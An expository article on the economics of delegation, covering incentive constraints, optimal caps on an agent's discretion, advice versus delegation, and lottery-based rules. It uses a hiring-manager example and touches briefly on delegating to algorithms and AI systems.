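# Delegating decisions to people and algorithms: incentive constraints and limits on discretion

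## Principals, agents and the places an algorithm can enter

Delegation means handing a decision or task to someone else, usually someone who knows more about it or has more time. Economists have studied it formally since the 1970s in two neighbouring fields. Contract theory studies how to pay people whose work is hard to observe, and mechanism design studies which rules lead self-interested people to share what they know and act on it as intended. Both fields model a principal, who holds the right to decide and may hand it over, and an agent, who receives it. Software now screens job applicants, recommends decisions and carries out whole projects, so economists have had to work out where an algorithm fits between principal and agent.

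Hiring is a simple example. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service work, something like data entry or answering calls. The firms bought an online questionnaire from a testing company, whose algorithm used each applicant's answers to assign a colour: green for high potential, yellow for moderate potential and red for the lowest rating. Hiring managers saw the colour alongside the résumé and the interview. They were encouraged to consider it, but could still hire a yellow applicant and turn down a green one. When a manager departs from the algorithm's recommendation in this way, it is called an override.

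Here the firm is the principal and the manager is the agent. The state is the fact on which the best decision depends, in this case how good a worker the applicant would be. Nobody observes this directly, but the manager knows more about it than the firm does from interviewing the applicant. Theorists usually simplify by assuming that the agent knows the state exactly.

The manager may also want something different from the firm. Hoffman and colleagues mention a study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. Bias, written $b$, is the gap between the decision the agent wants and the decision the principal wants in the same state. Suppose the manager chooses how many people to hire for a new team, and the firm's best number is $\theta$. A manager who enjoys running a large team wants $\theta + b$. With $b = 3$, the manager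 wants seven people when the firm wants four. A manager who shares the firm's aims but misreads interviews has no bias in this sense. A firm that sees only that its manager passed over a green applicant cannot tell whether the manager knew something the firm did not, had different aims or made a mistake.

### Hidden information and hidden effort

What the manager learned in the interview is hidden information, and how carefully the manager prepared for it is hidden effort. The principal cannot observe the agent's effort and so cannot pay for it directly, a problem called moral hazard. The Nobel Prize's *Contract theory* (2016), a background article for the public, attributes this problem to a conflict of interest combined with imperfect measurement. Both are necessary, because a fixed salary would be enough if managers' interests matched the firm's exactly, and the firm could pay for preparation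 if it could observe all of it.

A mechanism is the set of rules under which all this happens. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, defined it as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, set beforehand, assigns an outcome to every collection of messages (Nobel Prize, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, 2007). Hiring policies and auctions both fit this definition.

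Self-interest limits what any mechanism can achieve, and theorists write the limits as inequalities. Let $d(\theta)$ be the decision that follows when the agent reports state $\theta$, and let $U(d, \theta)$ be the agent's payoff from decision $d$ when the true state is $\theta$. The incentive constraint for hidden information requires that no false report $\theta'$ ever pays:

$$U(d(\theta), \theta) \ge U(d(\theta'), \theta)$$

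The participation constraint requires that the agent does at least as well by taking part as by walking away with an outside payoff $U_0$:

$$U(d(\theta), \theta) \ge U_0$$

Hidden effort has an incentive constraint of its own, and Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, works one out in numbers. A project costs 100. It returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position succeeds only a quarter of the time but collects private benefits worth 30. The investors see success or failure and never see diligence, so the most they can do is pay an amount $w$ for success. If the manager has no savings to forfeit, diligence requires

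$$\tfrac{1}{2}w \ge 30 + \tfrac{1}{4}w$$

which gives $w \ge 120$, or 60 on average. Participation would have required nothing at all, since the outside payoff in the example is zero. The investors would like to fine the manager for failure instead, but limited liability, the rule that payments to the agent cannot be negative, stops them. The extra 60 is a rent: pay above what it takes to make the agent join, left to them so that they put in effort. Run diligently, the project is worth 20 more than it costs. After the rent the investors lose 40, so they do not start it.

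Myerson then makes the chance of success depend on the manager's talent instead of diligence. Talent is fixed and known only to the manager, and the investors want an untalented manager to admit the lack of it. The manager has no reason to lie if running the project brings no profit. The payment of 120 that secured diligence would do harm here, because an untalented manager who claimed to be talented could expect a quarter of it, 30. So a payment that solves the problem of hidden effort can worsen the problem of hidden information, and an algorithm that removes one of these problems may change the other.

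### The revelation principle

A designer could invent any number of rules, with several rounds of messages, counter-offers and appeals. The revelation principle makes the search for a good set of rules manageable. A mechanism is in equilibrium when nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a mechanism with the same outcomes in which people report what they know and have no reason to lie.

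The proof writes new rules that give the same outcomes under honesty as the old rules gave under lying, as another of Myerson's examples shows. A seller values an object at 0 or 80, a buyer values it at 20 or 100, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose true value is 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. In one equilibrium, therefore, the seller always claims 80, the buyer answers honestly, and they trade at 90 whenever the buyer's value is 100. The mediator could instead have announced that they would ignore the seller's report and set a trade at 90 if the buyer reports 100. Both could then tell the truth without losing any profit, and every outcome would be the same as before.

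The revelation principle implies that if no honest mechanism can reach an outcome, no other mechanism can reach it either. This assumes a mediator who keeps to the announced rule. As Novikov (2026) points out in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, the principle does not guarantee good outcomes or that the honest equilibrium is the only one.

### Why a mechanism without payments is a list

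Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Novikov, who belongs to V. N. Burkov's Moscow school, dates a similar idea, Burkov's "fair play principle", to 1969–1971. Under this principle, each participant receives the plan that is best for them according to the preferences they report. The school later proved that telling the truth is always a participant's best choice exactly when the rules amount to giving them their favorite item from a menu that their own report cannot change. Delegation theory is largely based on this equivalence.

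It matters most where payments cannot depend on the decision. A manager on a fixed salary, for example, gets no bonus for hiring four people and pays no fine for hiring seven, so the principal can vary only the decision itself. Suppose an honest mechanism produces one definite decision for each report, and let $D$ be the list of all the decisions it can produce. In state $\theta$ the agent must like $d(\theta)$, the decision that follows an honest report, at least as much as anything else on $D$, because a false report could have obtained any of the other items. The principal can therefore drop the reports and let the agent choose from $D$. The agent will pick $d(\theta)$, provided ties are broken in the principal's favour. Conversely, if an agent chooses from any given list, the rule that assigns to each state the agent's choice in that state is an honest mechanism.

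This is why Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, could reduce the contract between a principal and an informed but biased agent to a set of permitted decisions, called the delegation set. Discretion is the amount of freedom this set leaves the agent. Interval delegation permits every decision between a floor and a cap. Under a cap of ten hires, the manager with $b = 3$ hires seven people when the firm wants four, and ten when the firm wants nine. Holmström's delegation problem is to find the best delegation set. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, treats this problem as the field's foundation.

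An agent who can walk away always has one option that the principal cannot remove. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who needs another party's approval, as a president needs the Senate's to appoint a judge. The proposer offers a menu $A$, and the other party chooses from $A$ plus the status quo.

The argument above covers only mechanisms that answer each report with a definite decision. A mechanism may also answer with a lottery, and the revelation principle gives no reason to ignore lotteries. They can arise in practice, as Kartik and colleagues suggest when they describe a judicial nominee with hardly any written record as in effect a lottery over judicial views. Every randomly drawn list of options corresponds to some random mechanism that the agent answers honestly, but the reverse can fail. *Delegation without Priors* (2026)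 explains the difference by timing. With a random list, the agent chooses after the draw, so the choice has to be the agent's best from every list that might come up, and the draw is the same in every state. With a random mechanism, the agent compares whole lotteries before the draw.

### Five roles for an algorithm

An algorithm can replace the agent, inform the agent, be available as a possible replacement, serve its builder's aims, or act for a person who faces someone else's mechanism. One product can do several of these. The colour test, for example, informed managers, but it also came from a company with a commercial interest.

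Suppose first that the firm removes the managers and hires strictly by colour. The managers' constraints no longer apply, because the program draws no salary and has no outside offer. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add that an AI system has no significant cost of effort once someone has paid to develop it. The 30 in Myerson's inequality becomes zero, and the rent disappears.

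When a firm delegates to a program, someone has to write down what the firm wants. A manager told to find good people fills in the rest from experience, whereas a program works from the objective its developers specified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two resulting gaps. Nobody can write down the principal's objective completely, and the system acts on inputs the principal never sees. Bonuses cannot close either gap, which leaves monitoring and built-in limits on what the program may do. Such a limit is a delegation set. Monitoring takes human effort, so although the firm no longer has to motivate a manager to hire carefully, it has to motivate a reviewer to check the program's work carefully. In the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a human reviewer chooses an effort level $e$ at cost $c(e)$ and catches an AI error with probability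 $q(e)$; any error the reviewer misses goes through.

Applicants also have interests, and their answers are the program's data. An applicant who suspects that a personality question affects the colour has a reason to give the favourable answer even if it is untrue. Applicants had the same incentive in interviews, but when a firm hires by colour alone, no interviewer is there to doubt what they say.

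An algorithm that only informs the agent removes less of the incentive problem. The firm can also read a test score, so the manager has less private knowledge to misuse, and the incentive constraint for hidden information loosens. The manager keeps decision authority, the right to make the final choice. Since the colour test, *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, has reported a field experiment with 70,000 applicants in which AI voice agents conducted some of the interviews and human recruiters then evaluated them and made the decisions. When the AI conducts the interview, the recruiter no longer needs an incentive to interview well, but still needs one to study the interview and look for whatever it missed. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority,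 which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still sign off on the decisions.

An algorithm can affect delegation even when it makes no decision, because the principal could turn to it. Athey and colleagues describe a "backstop" arrangement in which the human decides, and the AI's choice takes effect only if the human has found nothing worth proposing. The principal then depends less on the agent's participation, because the work can still get done if the agent refuses. But the fallback also changes what the agent loses by not trying, so it enters the agent's incentive constraint. If the algorithm can also take the agent's job, the principal faces a constraint too, because a promise to keep an agent who performs well motivates the agent only if the principal will still want to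 honour it once the algorithm is good enough.

The claim that AI does not shirk applies at most to the program, and someone sells the program. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a seller who answers a client's task with either a cheap language model $L$ or a capable, expensive one $H$, and who also decides how many tokens (units of text) to spend on it. The client sees only the quality of the result, $q$. If the seller receives a share $\alpha$ of its value and pays $c$ per token, then using the better model requires

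$$\alpha q_H(x_H) - c_H x_H \ge \alpha q_L(x_L) - c_L x_L$$

where $x_H$ and $x_L$ are the token budgets the seller would choose with each model. This is a moral-hazard constraint of the ordinary kind, with a computing bill where the manager's effort used to be. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, give the example of a user who submits medical records for summary and cannot see which model did the work. They go further and treat the AI agent itself as a maximiser of money, which, as they acknowledge, partly conflates the program with its provider. The inequality needs only the provider's interest.

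Hidden information can also concern the algorithm itself. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer chooses which patient data to give an AI that will guide heart surgery decisions, without knowing whether the AI's aims match or oppose the designer's. An employer has the same doubt about a new manager but can offer the manager a bonus, which the designer cannot do with an AI.

In the remaining role, the algorithm acts on behalf of the agent. Novikov observes that since 2023 learning AI systems have become participants in mechanisms as well as designers of them. When an applicant lets an AI assistant fill in the firm's questionnaire, the applicant is the assistant's principal, while the firm still sets the rules. The assistant works out the most advantageous answer for the applicant, as the mediator does for every participant in the proof of the revelation principle. This creates a new incentive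 constraint between the applicant and the assistant, because the applicant will describe their skills and wishes truthfully only if this lets the assistant serve them better than a convenient story would. The firm's constraint also becomes harder to meet, because the firm may have relied on applicants not bothering to find the best false answer, and finding one now takes them almost no effort.

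## How much freedom to give an informed agent with different aims

A larger delegation set lets the agent act on what they know, but also lets them pursue their own aims. Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977, and economists still explain it with one special case simple enough to solve by hand. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) calls this case the uniform-quadratic-constant setting, after its three assumptions.

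The state $\theta$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, so every value in that range is equally likely. The agent knows $\theta$, but the principal knows only its distribution. A decision $y$ gives the principal a loss of $(y-\theta)^2$ and the agent a loss of $(y-\theta-b)^2$. These losses are quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the loss. The bias $b$ is positive and constant, so the agent always wants the decision $\theta+b$.

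In the hiring manager's case, 1 stands for 20 hires, so the firm's best number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. A manager with $b = 0.25$ always wants five more people than the firm does.

If the firm ignored the manager and always hired ten people, its expected loss would be the variance of the state, $1/12$, or about 0.083. If it gave the manager full freedom, it would lose $b^2$ in every state, which is 0.0625 here. Full freedom is better than ignoring the manager until $b$ reaches about 0.29, but a cap gives a lower expected loss than either.

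### Deriving the best cap

Suppose the firm permits every decision up to a cap $c$. The manager takes $\theta+b$ as long as the cap allows it, and takes $c$ otherwise. The cap therefore starts to bind at the state $\hat\theta = c-b$, and the firm's expected loss is

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta$$

A small change in the cap affects the decision only in states above $\hat\theta$, and in all of those states the manager hires the same number. So the firm should set the cap at the number it would choose itself if it knew only that the state was at least $\hat\theta$. With quadratic losses, that number is the average of those states:

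$$\hat\theta + b = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \hat\theta]$$

The average of the states between $\hat\theta$ and 1 is $(1+\hat\theta)/2$. Setting the cap, $\hat\theta+b$, equal to this average gives $\hat\theta = 1-2b$ and a cap of $1-b$. The derivative of $L(c)$ is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, and setting it to zero gives the same cap.

The cap binds in a share $2b$ of all states. There the firm gets a single decision at the middle of a stretch of length $2b$, so its average loss is the variance within that stretch, $(2b)^2/12 = b^2/3$. In the remaining states it still loses $b^2$. Altogether,

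$$L = (1-2b)\,b^2 + 2b\cdot\frac{b^2}{3} = b^2 - \frac{4}{3}b^3$$

With $b = 0.25$, the cap is 0.75, or fifteen hires, and it binds whenever the firm wants more than ten. The expected loss falls to 0.042. The square root of the expected loss, converted to hires, gives a typical error of 4.1 hires with the cap, compared with 5 with full freedom and 5.8 with a fixed decision.

The cap helps because it binds only in the high states, where it discards the manager's information, an average loss of $b^2/3$, but removes a bias that caused a loss of $b^2$. In this model, it doesn't make the outcome worse in any state. Where the cap starts to bind, the manager still hires $b$ too many. As the state rises, this error shrinks to zero and then turns negative. In the highest state the manager hires $b$ too few, which is no larger an error than without the cap. With a lower cap, the manager would hire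 more than $b$ too few in the highest states.

In states above $1-b$, the firm and the manager both want to exceed the cap. The firm still does not raise it, because the manager would also use the extra room in lower states.

As the bias grows, the permitted range shrinks. The manager uses only decisions from $b$ to $1-b$, a width of $1-2b$. At $b=0.1$ the cap is eighteen hires and binds in a fifth of states. At $b=0.4$ the cap is twelve and binds in four fifths of states. When $b$ is $1/2$ or more, it is best to give the manager no discretion. The manager would never want fewer than ten people, so permission to hire fewer is of no use, and the manager would use permission to hire more in too many states. Ball and Gao state the general result that the best cap falls if the agent's bias rises in every state, even when the size of the bias differs across states.

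### When no other list does better

The calculation found the best cap, but a delegation set could also have gaps, such as "up to eight, or exactly fifteen". Holmström mostly compared single intervals. Amador and Bagwell (2013) note in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* that his proof that an interval is best among all delegation sets covers only a specific quadratic example. Much of the later work is about how far that result extends.

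If the firm removes all decisions within a distance $\delta$ of some point in the middle of the permitted range, a manager whose favourite decision falls in this hole moves to the nearest edge. When all states are equally likely, the moves up and down cancel on average, so the average bias is still $b$. But the decisions are more scattered, which adds $\delta^2/3$ to the firm's average loss in those states. A cap avoids this because it leaves no permitted decisions above it for the manager to move up to.

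When states are not equally likely, the moves need not cancel. Let $f(\theta)$ be the density of the state, which measures how likely the values near $\theta$ are, and let $f'(\theta)$ be its slope. If the density is falling, more states lie in the lower half of the hole than in the upper half, so the hole lowers the average decision. For a small hole, the change in the firm's loss is proportional to $1 + b\,f'(\theta)/f(\theta)$. A hole therefore hurts the firm as long as

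$$\frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} > -\frac{1}{b}$$

Ball and Gao use this condition to obtain an interval for a constant bias. It ensures that the density never falls by more than a factor of about 2.7 over any stretch of length $b$.

If the density falls faster than that, leaving a gap in the permitted choices can help the firm. Suppose the manager always wants to hire three more people than the firm needs, and the firm usually needs five or fewer but occasionally needs about ten. The firm could permit "up to five, or exactly twelve". When it needs five, the manager wants eight, which is closer to five than to twelve, so they hire five. When it needs ten, they want thirteen and hire twelve. The gap deters the manager from hiring more than five when the firm needs five or fewer, because the only larger option is twelve. If the firm needs six, however, the manager also hires twelve, so the rule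 suits only a firm that rarely needs six.

The condition is easier to satisfy when the bias is smaller. With a bias of one hire on the scale of twenty, it fails only if the density falls by a factor of 2.7 from one hire to the next. Alonso and Matouschek reached a similar conclusion for quadratic losses and a bias that may vary with the state in any way. Their necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be best holds when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. They also worked out when delegation has any value. With a constant bias and the density condition above, it has value if $b$ is smaller than the distance between the lowest state and the average state. Otherwise it has none, because even in the lowest state the agent wants at least as much as the principal would choose knowing nothing.

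Amador and Bagwell drop the assumption of quadratic losses. A hole can lower the average decision but increases scatter, so its value depends on how much the principal dislikes scatter. They measure this by comparing the curvature of the two payoffs, meaning how fast the loss from an extra unit of error grows. In one convenient case, the agent always wants more than the principal does, and the difference between their payoffs depends on the decision but not directly on the state. A cap is then best in a broad range of settings if the density never falls and the agent's payoff is nowhere more than twice as curved as the principal's.

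Trade agreements are one application of delegation theory. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate a maximum for each tariff, and many of them charge less than the maximum. In the model, each government learns privately how much pressure its import-competing industries are exerting. It charges the maximum when the pressure is strong and less when it is weak. The model accounts for both the caps and the tariffs set below them, although governments would also set tariffs below caps that they had agreed on for other reasons.

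### When the bias changes with the state

Some agents are too cautious. They want more than the principal does in low states and less in high ones, and a cap is the wrong way to limit their discretion.

Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved the case in which the state is uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic and both parties' favourite decisions are linear in the state. The best delegation set is still an interval if the bias does not vary much with the state, but it contains only two decisions if the bias varies enough. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, rederived this result with a more general method and gave the exact range of parameters.

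As an example within that range, suppose the agent's favourite decision is $x$, uniform between 0 and 1, and the principal wants $3x-1$, which changes three times as much as $x$ does. The best delegation set is then $\{-0.25,\ 1.25\}$. Both options are more extreme than anything the agent would choose freely. The agent picks the low one when $x$ is below one half and the high one otherwise, so the principal at least gets a large reaction in the right direction. The principal's expected loss is 0.19, compared with 0.33 under full freedom and 0.75 under the best fixed decision.

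The agent loses 0.27 on average when choosing between the two extremes, but would have lost only 0.083 under the fixed decision of 0.5, so they would prefer not to be consulted. Melumad and Shibano showed that when the two parties disagree enough, communication helps the decision-maker and harms the informed party. They suggested this as a possible reason why laws and regulations sometimes limit the information that decision-makers may demand.

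Two-point sets and intervals are built from the same parts. In the rules that Amador and colleagues consider, the incentive constraint without payments means that over any stretch of states, the agent gets either their favourite decision in each state or the same decision throughout. The decision can jump only between two constant stretches, at a state where the agent is indifferent between them. Amador and colleagues call these rules "escalators and stairs".

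Another example uses both parts. The agent again wants $x$, but the principal wants 0 in low states, 1 in high states, and a steep rise in between. If the rise runs from about 0.31 to 0.69, the best delegation set permits only decisions from 0 to 0.125 and from 0.875 to 1, so the agent can adjust the decision near either extreme but cannot choose an intermediate one.

### Bundling decisions

Giving an agent with a bias of one half or more discretion over a single decision is worthless. Kleiner (2026) shows in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* that discretion can still be valuable when the same agent makes two decisions.

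Suppose the manager staffs two teams and wants ten more people on each than is best for the firm, so $b = 0.5$. The best numbers for the two teams are independent of each other. If the firm treats the teams separately, it does best to give each ten people. But it can also fix the total at twenty and let the manager divide them. Because the manager wants extra people equally for both teams, he divides the staff exactly as the firm would. The expected loss per team falls from 0.083 to 0.042, however large the bias is. Kleiner proves that fixing the total is the best mechanism in the uniform example when $b$ is at least one half.

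For smaller biases the best arrangement is harder to describe. The manager may exceed the usual cap on one team in exchange for restraint on the other, but the restraint required for a given increase varies, so a simple budget for the total is not quite optimal. The gain from bundling also depends on the bias being similar across decisions, because a manager with a favourite team would use the freedom to give that team more of the staff.

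### Delegating compared with asking for advice

A firm that distrusts its manager might prefer to keep the decision and only ask what the manager thinks. Crawford and Sobel analysed this kind of advice in 1982. In their model, the agent sends a message that the principal can't verify and that doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. The principal then does whatever seems best given the message.

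When $b=0.1$, the manager wants to hire two more people than is best for the firm. The manager cannot credibly report the firm's exact best number, because if the firm believed the report, the manager would exaggerate. But the manager can credibly say "few" or "many". In the most informative equilibrium, "few" means that the best number is below six, and the firm hires three people, the average of that range. "Many" means six or more, and the firm hires thirteen. If the best number is exactly six, the manager wants eight, which is equally far from three and thirteen, so the manager never gains by switching messages.

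An equilibrium with $N$ different messages exists only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. Three messages would require a bias below $1/12$, so at $b = 0.1$ two are the most the manager can use. The firm's expected loss with $N$ messages is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

which comes to 0.031 here. Full delegation costs 0.010, a third as much, and capped delegation costs 0.0087.

Dessein drew the general lesson in 2002 that the firm does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice whenever the advice would convey any information. In the uniform case, this follows directly from the formula. With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least $b^2$, which is the firm's whole loss under full delegation. The firm's suspicion makes the advice vague, and the firm loses more from that vagueness than it would from the bias it was trying to avoid.

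| Bias $b$ | Fixed decision | Best advice | Full freedom | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When $b$ is 0.25 or higher, the firm learns nothing from the manager's advice. The table also shows that a cap adds little when the bias is small. At $b = 0.05$, almost all of the gain comes from letting the manager decide, and the cap adds only another 0.0002.

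An agent who gives advice in effect chooses from a delegation set, made up of the decisions that the possible messages lead to. The principal could offer that same set directly, so the best delegation set is never worse for the principal than advice. In the example with two messages, the set produced by advice has only two options, 3 hires or 13.

### If the principal can go back on the promise

This comparison assumes that the firm keeps its word. With $b=0.25$, the firm has no reason to break it when the manager hires fifteen, the most the cap allows. That choice reveals only that the firm's best number is at least ten, and the firm would choose fifteen itself if that were all it knew. But a manager who picks twelve reveals that the firm's best number is seven, so the firm would then want to overrule the manager and hire seven.

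If managers expect the firm to overrule decisions it knows to be too high, their choices become only advice, and at this bias advice is worthless. The expected loss then rises from 0.042 back to 0.083. So the firm has to promise not to overrule those decisions.

A firm that faces the same problem repeatedly may keep its promise not to overrule managers in order to protect its reputation. Suppose managers who learn of one broken promise never trust the firm again, so that it can only ask for advice from then on. Overruling a manager gains the firm $b^2$ once, but in every later period it loses the difference between its payoffs from capped delegation and from advice. At $b=0.1$, the firm keeps its promise if it values a loss in the next period at least 0.31 times as much as the same loss today. At $b=0.25$, the threshold is 0.6. A larger bias makes overruling more tempting, so the firm must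 be more patient to keep its promise.

Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational Delegation*, solved this repeated problem for every degree of patience, with one long-lived principal and a new agent in each period. They found that for small biases, threshold delegation, a form of capped delegation, is best for almost all distributions of the state. Caps can therefore work without a court-enforceable contract, provided later agents learn how the principal treated earlier ones.

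### Payments, paperwork and lotteries

If payments could depend on the decision, the firm would not need a cap. It could charge the manager $2b$ for each unit of $y$. The manager would then minimise $(y-\theta-b)^2 + 2by$ by choosing $y=\theta$, which is what the firm wants in every state. The firm could return the average charge as part of the salary.

Limited liability can make this solution too expensive. If the firm cannot charge the manager, it has to offer a bonus of $2b$ for each unit by which the manager's choice falls below 1. The manager's incentive is the same, but the firm pays $b$ on average. With $b=0.25$, and with money measured in the same units as the losses, the firm would pay an average of 0.25 to eliminate a loss of 0.042. It should keep the cap unless it can cut the manager's salary by the same amount as the average bonus.

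Intermediate cases arise when part of each payment is wasted, as may happen with payments between governments. Amador and Bagwell find that a cap remains best in their trade models if the waste is large enough, but that governments can do better than a simple cap if the waste is small enough.

The agent may also pay the principal for freedom. At $b=0.4$, a firm choosing only between full freedom and a fixed decision prefers the fixed decision, because full freedom would cost it an extra 0.077. But the manager loses 0.243 under the fixed decision and nothing under full freedom, so they could compensate the firm and still be better off. *Authority, communication, and internal markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) studies bargains of this kind, in which the agent may charge a fee or offer a side payment. In the paper's equilibrium, the principal chooses whatever maximises the two parties'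 combined payoff, and payments can lead a principal to delegate authority they would otherwise have kept.

Where payments are impossible, an organisation can still make some decisions tedious, a deliberate waste that economists call "money burning". In the earlier example with $b=0.25$ and a cap of fifteen hires, the firm could also permit exactly twenty hires if the manager completes paperwork that adds 0.1 to each party's loss. The manager will do this only when the firm's best number is above 16.5. In those states, hiring twenty rather than fifteen reduces the firm's loss by 0.019 on average, but the paperwork adds 0.1 each time. Amador and Bagwell's results imply that no schedule of paperwork improves on the plain cap in this model.

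However, their conditions for a plain cap become stricter when paperwork is available and the principal's payoff is more curved than the agent's. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) likewise finds that the best contract can include pure waste, even though the principal pays for it through the agent's participation constraint.

American trade law has limited the president's discretion by capping tariff cuts and by requiring explanations for some of them. Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, treat Congress as the principal and the president, who tends to want lower tariffs, as the agent. The limit is therefore a floor on tariffs. In 1934 Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50%, and in 1958 cuts of up to 20%, with larger cuts allowed for very high tariffs. Some renewals of the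 law added a "peril point" for each good, below which a lower tariff might seriously harm domestic producers. The president could go below it but had to explain the decision to Congress.

In Bagwell and Amador's model, a plain floor is best, with no money burned, if the bias is small and the density does not fall. If the political damage from explaining a breach of the peril points was pure waste, Congress should have made it great enough that presidents never chose to breach them. One episode that fits is the trade talks of 1961–62, when American negotiators could not match a European offer of 20% tariff cuts for fear of breaching the peril points.

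A lottery over decisions works much like paperwork. With quadratic losses, replacing a definite decision $m$ with a lottery of average $m$ and variance $v$ adds $v$ to each party's expected loss. The firm could therefore discourage high requests by making their outcome uncertain, but this would also increase its own expected loss. Kováč and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, proved that with quadratic payoffs and a regularity condition on the distribution and the bias, the best mechanism uses no lotteries. The uniform model meets that condition, so the cap of $1-b$ is best even when lotteries are allowed.

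With other payoffs, lotteries can help the principal a great deal. Kováč and Mylovanov's 2006 working paper gives an example where random mechanisms come arbitrarily close to giving the principal the ideal decision in every state. Kleiner describes one way randomness becomes useful. Suppose an agent makes several decisions, and the principal cares little about those on which the two agree. The principal can then punish the agent by adding risk to those decisions, with almost no harm to the principal, and every optimal mechanism includes such risk.

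### If the agent can leave, or the principal misjudges the bias

The uniform model also assumes that the manager already knows the state and will stay whatever the cap is. Ball and Gao show that if the agent has to spend effort to learn the state, the best delegation set can include a gap that makes staying uninformed worse for the agent. If the agent can leave, the principal has to make staying attractive. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, prove that with a constant bias and a well-behaved density, the principal grants more discretion when the agent has better outside options. Two managers with the same bias may therefore need different caps if one has better offers elsewhere.

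The cap also depends on $b$, which the firm has to estimate. Suppose it believes the bias is $\hat b$ and sets the cap at $1-\hat b$. Putting this cap into the loss formula shows that the mistake costs

$$\frac{(\hat b-b)^2(\hat b+2b)}{3}$$

on top of the lowest possible loss. If the true bias is 0.25 and the firm believes it is 0.1, the loss rises from 0.042 to 0.046, still well below the 0.0625 of full freedom. The opposite mistake is worse in relative terms. If the true bias is 0.1 and the firm believes it is 0.25, the loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.012, and the firm would have done better with no cap at all.

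In this model, a cap based on an estimate beats full freedom exactly when the estimate is less than twice the true bias. A firm that is unsure should therefore worry more about being too strict with a manager who nearly shares its aims than about being too lenient with one who does not. It might also try to learn the bias by offering managers a choice between different sets of permitted decisions. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, this is not worth doing if the firm's payoff is sufficiently curved, because the best contract then sets the same cap for every manager.

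## Setting limits without knowing the odds or the agent's bias

The cap of $1-b$ was best because every state was equally likely. A firm that opens a branch in an unfamiliar city may have no idea how often such a branch needs four people and how often it needs sixteen. It may also know little about the manager it sends there. It can still look for a rule that does tolerably well in every state.

### Judging a rule by its worst state

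Regret is how much worse the principal does in a given state than if they had known the state and decided for themselves. With quadratic losses, an informed principal would lose nothing, so regret in state $\theta$ equals the loss $(y-\theta)^2$. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret over all states. To find one, the principal needs to know the range of the states but not their probabilities.

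*Delegation without Priors* applies this criterion to the model of the previous section, with a constant bias $b$ and states between 0 and 1. If the firm fixes the delegation set in advance, the smallest worst-case regret is $\min\{b^2, 1/4\}$. If the manager makes the same decision in every state, the firm does best to fix that decision at 1/2, and it loses 1/4 when the state is 0 or 1. If the manager's decision varies with the state, either the manager sometimes chooses a decision so high that the firm loses more than $b^2$, or the delegation set contains the manager's favourite decision in at least one state, where the firm loses exactly $b^2$.

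By this criterion, full freedom is best up to $b = 1/2$ and no freedom is best above that. For small biases, a cap of $1-b$ is just as good as full freedom, since it never leaves the firm worse off. So a firm that no longer trusts its estimate of the odds can keep that cap without raising its worst-case loss.

### Drawing the permitted decisions by lot

Let $b = 1/2$, so the manager always wants ten more people than the firm does. Giving the manager full freedom and fixing the number of hires at ten both have a worst-case loss of 1/4, which corresponds to an error of ten hires. The firm can do better by drawing the list of permitted numbers at random. With probability 1/3 it permits exactly five hires (the set $\{1/4\}$), and with probability 2/3 it permits anything from ten to twenty (the set $[1/2, 1]$). The manager sees the draw and then chooses.

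| Firm's best number | Loss if only five is allowed | Loss if ten to twenty is allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 10 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 20 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The average loss is no higher in any other state, so the worst case falls from 1/4 to 3/16. The lottery helps because the two lists produce large losses in different states. But the guarantee covers only the average over draws. If the firm needs twenty people and the draw permits five, it loses 9/16, more than it could lose under either fixed rule. This risk matters less to a firm opening fifty branches than to a firm opening one, because its losses average out over many draws.

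The best random rule has three parts. A default decision $a_0$ is always available. The rule always excludes a range of decisions just above the default. Beyond this gap there is usually an interval from which the manager may choose freely, with a floor and a ceiling that the firm draws at random, though in some draws the manager gets only the default. The default is

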